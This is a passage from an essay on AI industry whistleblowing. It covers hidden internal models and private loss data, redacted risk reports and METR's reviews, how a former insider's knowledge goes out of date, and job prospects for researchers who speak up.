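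The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow, since a public release requires safeguards, legal review and extra training that do nothing for a company's own research. He proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days. Such a rule would also reduce how much only insiders know.

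AI companies keep measurements private as well as models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this measure had improved about seven times faster since February than from 2022 to 2025. The public therefore got the figures nine months after the change began. Insiders knew of the trend for less time than that, because nobody could have recognised it from one model in February.

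In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company had hesitated to publish the data because it showed competitors where OpenAI stood (Pachocki, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* praised the disclosure as rare (Raschka, 2026). Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer also said that AI companies seldom share such data (Kaplan, 2026).

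A careful outsider could have suspected much of what the companies later confirmed from public information. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) noted that OpenAI's president had publicly described a model from around March as the result of two years of research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a similar acceleration at Anthropic was visible in public benchmark scores. But a regulator would find it hard to act on a suspicion without the companies' figures.

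Anthropic's August risk report gives a more direct measure of the gap because it had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". An employee who had read both would have known in August that the company was less sure than it sounded. The public found out in November, when METR reported on the private version, so the employee would have known two to three months earlier, which is close to Shlegeris's estimate.

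METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Its employees therefore still know things that an evaluator is not allowed to publish.

### Standards, and someone to enforce them

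Richard Bowen's staff could check each loan file against written rules, so he could say that 60% of the loans Citigroup bought were defective. AI companies' safety thresholds are harder to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not say for certain, even with the private report and extensive internal data. An employee who reported a breach in August could not have proved it, and Anthropic would have had trouble disproving the claim.

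Beri and Baker warn that an employee may be unable to tell whether an AI system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it. This makes AI more like nuclear power than banking, since the engineers who left General Electric often agreed with the company about the facts but disagreed about how much those facts mattered.

AI developers face a growing number of written rules. METR's *Notes* include a guide for developers' staff to safety regulations from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said AI companies agreed to establish safety standards under the White House Accords. Standards are clearest when a company has made a specific promise or an older law applies, such as one against fraud, and weakest for forecasts of catastrophe.

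Anthropic became more like the companies in the older cases when it listed its shares this autumn, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now protects employees who report that it has deceived shareholders.

Several bodies can receive reports about AI, but they have little or no record of acting on them. Shlegeris notes that California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Officials could compare these reports with what an employee tells them, if the office has staff who understand both.

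Experience in other industries suggests that even a successful report may not end an organisation's problems. In at least 67% of the cases Beri and Baker studied, the organisation had already had a whistleblower, and in at least 53% it had another later. Most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, so some would have had several cases simply because of their size.

### How inside knowledge ages

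Suppose an accountant left her job two years ago and kept copies of invoices that her company had faked. She has learned nothing about the company since, but the invoices prove as much as they did when she left. A court can still use them unless the time limit for a lawsuit has passed.

An engineer who knows the cooling system of a reactor that is still running can explain how a particular valve fails and how to inspect it. He needs to find out whether the owner has replaced the valve, but the rest of his knowledge still applies.

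Marta, the imaginary test engineer, knew a model that her company has since replaced several times. OpenAI's published record covers 13 models over about four years, or roughly one every four months. At that pace, six newer models would have appeared since she left. She can still explain what a four-week test finds that a one-week test misses, and suggest questions for a regulator to ask, but she cannot say whether the current model is dangerous. If the old model had injured someone who then sued, however, her evidence would be as useful as the accountant's.

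Technical knowledge probably loses value according to how much the models change, not how many months pass. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. At double the old rate, someone who left six months ago has missed what used to be a year of progress. At 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, they have missed what used to be about 8 to 18 months of progress. If the rate has doubled, 2.5 months of foresight now covers what used to be about five months of progress.

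The pace of progress also varies from year to year. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's first stage of training improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. An employee who left in 2023 could have remained fairly well informed about that stage until late 2025, though not about the later stages, where most of the progress was happening. An employee who left in January 2026 was out of date within months.

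Companies' precautions suggest how long they expect secrets to stay valuable. DeepMind has paid some departing researchers their normal salaries to stay away from rivals for six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. DeepMind would be unlikely to pay researchers for up to a year to protect information it expected to become worthless in ten weeks. But these measures protect commercial secrets, which may become outdated at a different rate from knowledge of dangers.

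Marta also knows how her company makes decisions. She may remember that the head of testing gave in whenever a release date approached, which could stay true through several models if the same person faces the same pressure. Shlegeris would like to know how people at the companies react to evidence that a model is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and whether they decide well under pressure. He thinks outsiders find this hard to judge even though it isn't really secret. Such information would help a competitor much less than a training method, so companies have a weaker case for keeping it confidential.

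Even this knowledge goes out of date quickly because the companies are growing. Nolan cites estimates by the data company Zeki that research and engineering staff have increased by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At those rates, if someone left two years ago, at least 84% of Anthropic's current researchers and engineers, 74% of OpenAI's and 38% of DeepMind's would have joined since then.

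Leaders of AI companies change more slowly than the teams under them. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei still run their companies, although Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026. A former insider can therefore speak more confidently about a chief executive who is still there than about teams that have mostly formed since she left. Before relying on her account of the head of testing, a legislator should ask who has the job now.

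### Jobs for researchers who leave

Only two of the 22 insiders in the pharmaceutical court cases stayed in their industry. AI researchers who leave a developer have much better prospects. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these jobs for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about two by the third quarter of 2026, but the company was still growing.

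Researchers often move directly between rivals. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the researcher Lilian Weng, who left the start-up she co-founded and was reportedly rejoining OpenAI within days.

Few of these people had criticised their employers in public, so the figures do not show how companies treat whistleblowers. Jan Leike's case is more relevant. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month in an almost identical job, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). Several other critics of OpenAI have since found good jobs.

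A company that presents itself as careful can benefit from hiring a competitor's critic. Lazzaro suggested that a reputation for safety was helping Anthropic recruit. A drug company has less reason to hire a sales representative who sued a competitor over marketing methods it may use itself. But rivals have less reason to hire an AI researcher who thinks every developer should stop than one who objects to a single company.

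Employers may also be wary of people who copy documents. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, for allegedly extracting confidential information from job applicants. A company that fears such lawsuits might prefer to hire a critic who took no files from their previous employer.

The AI job market is also small enough for informal blacklisting to work. Three companies hired 60% of the people who left DeepMind, so refusals from a few companies could rule out most of the usual jobs. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. Demand for researchers may also fall. According to Axios, some researchers worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research.

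Far fewer jobs let a researcher examine current models without working for a developer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Nobody seems to publish a current count of these independent jobs, but they must be a small fraction of the 20,900 that Zeki tracked. A researcher who speaks up can therefore probably find another job more easily than she can find an independent one.

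Zeki's figures also exclude managers and non-technical staff. A policy adviser or a contractor who rates chatbot answers may have much more trouble finding work after speaking up, as many whistleblowers in other industries did.

### Which findings carry over

| Earlier finding | Does it apply to AI developers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most people who know of wrongdoing stay silent | Probably | Contracts, unsold shares and friendships all discourage AI staff from speaking |
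| Documents persuade officials better than opinions | Yes | Leaked documents led to some of the clearest changes at technology companies |
| Companies resist changes that cost them a lot | Yes | OpenAI quickly dropped its exit terms but has not visibly lengthened its safety tests |
| Pharmaceutical whistleblowers rarely stay in their industry | Not for sought-after researchers | Rival developers hire them |
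| Knowledge of a design can stay useful for decades | Not for most models | Developers replace models within months |
| Old records can still win a case | Yes, for past wrongdoing | Courts examine what a company did at the time |
| Rewards bring in more reports | Not yet clear | The SEC pays for reports of securities fraud, but no programme rewards reports of lawful dangers |
| An insider's help goes with faster action and larger penalties | Not yet clear | The new AI authorities have too short a record |
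| Whistleblowers' incomes fall by about 7% to 9% on average | Not yet clear | Nobody has compared AI whistleblowers with similar colleagues |

At least 77% of the insiders Beri and Baker studied first reported the problem while they still worked for the organisation. Many of the best-known AI insiders spoke as they left or afterwards, so findings from the older cases apply less well to them.

The wrongdoing in those cases also tended to last long enough for officials to investigate before it ended. The median length was about three years among the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date. But a dangerous AI model may be in use for only a few months. The pharmaceutical cases took an average of 4.9 years to close, and a developer working at OpenAI's pace would train about 15 new models in that time.

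Official channels that worked against fraud may therefore be too slow to stop the release of a particular model. They are better suited to practices that continue from one model to the next. If Marta's company cuts every safety test to one week, her report will still matter after the company has replaced the model she tested.
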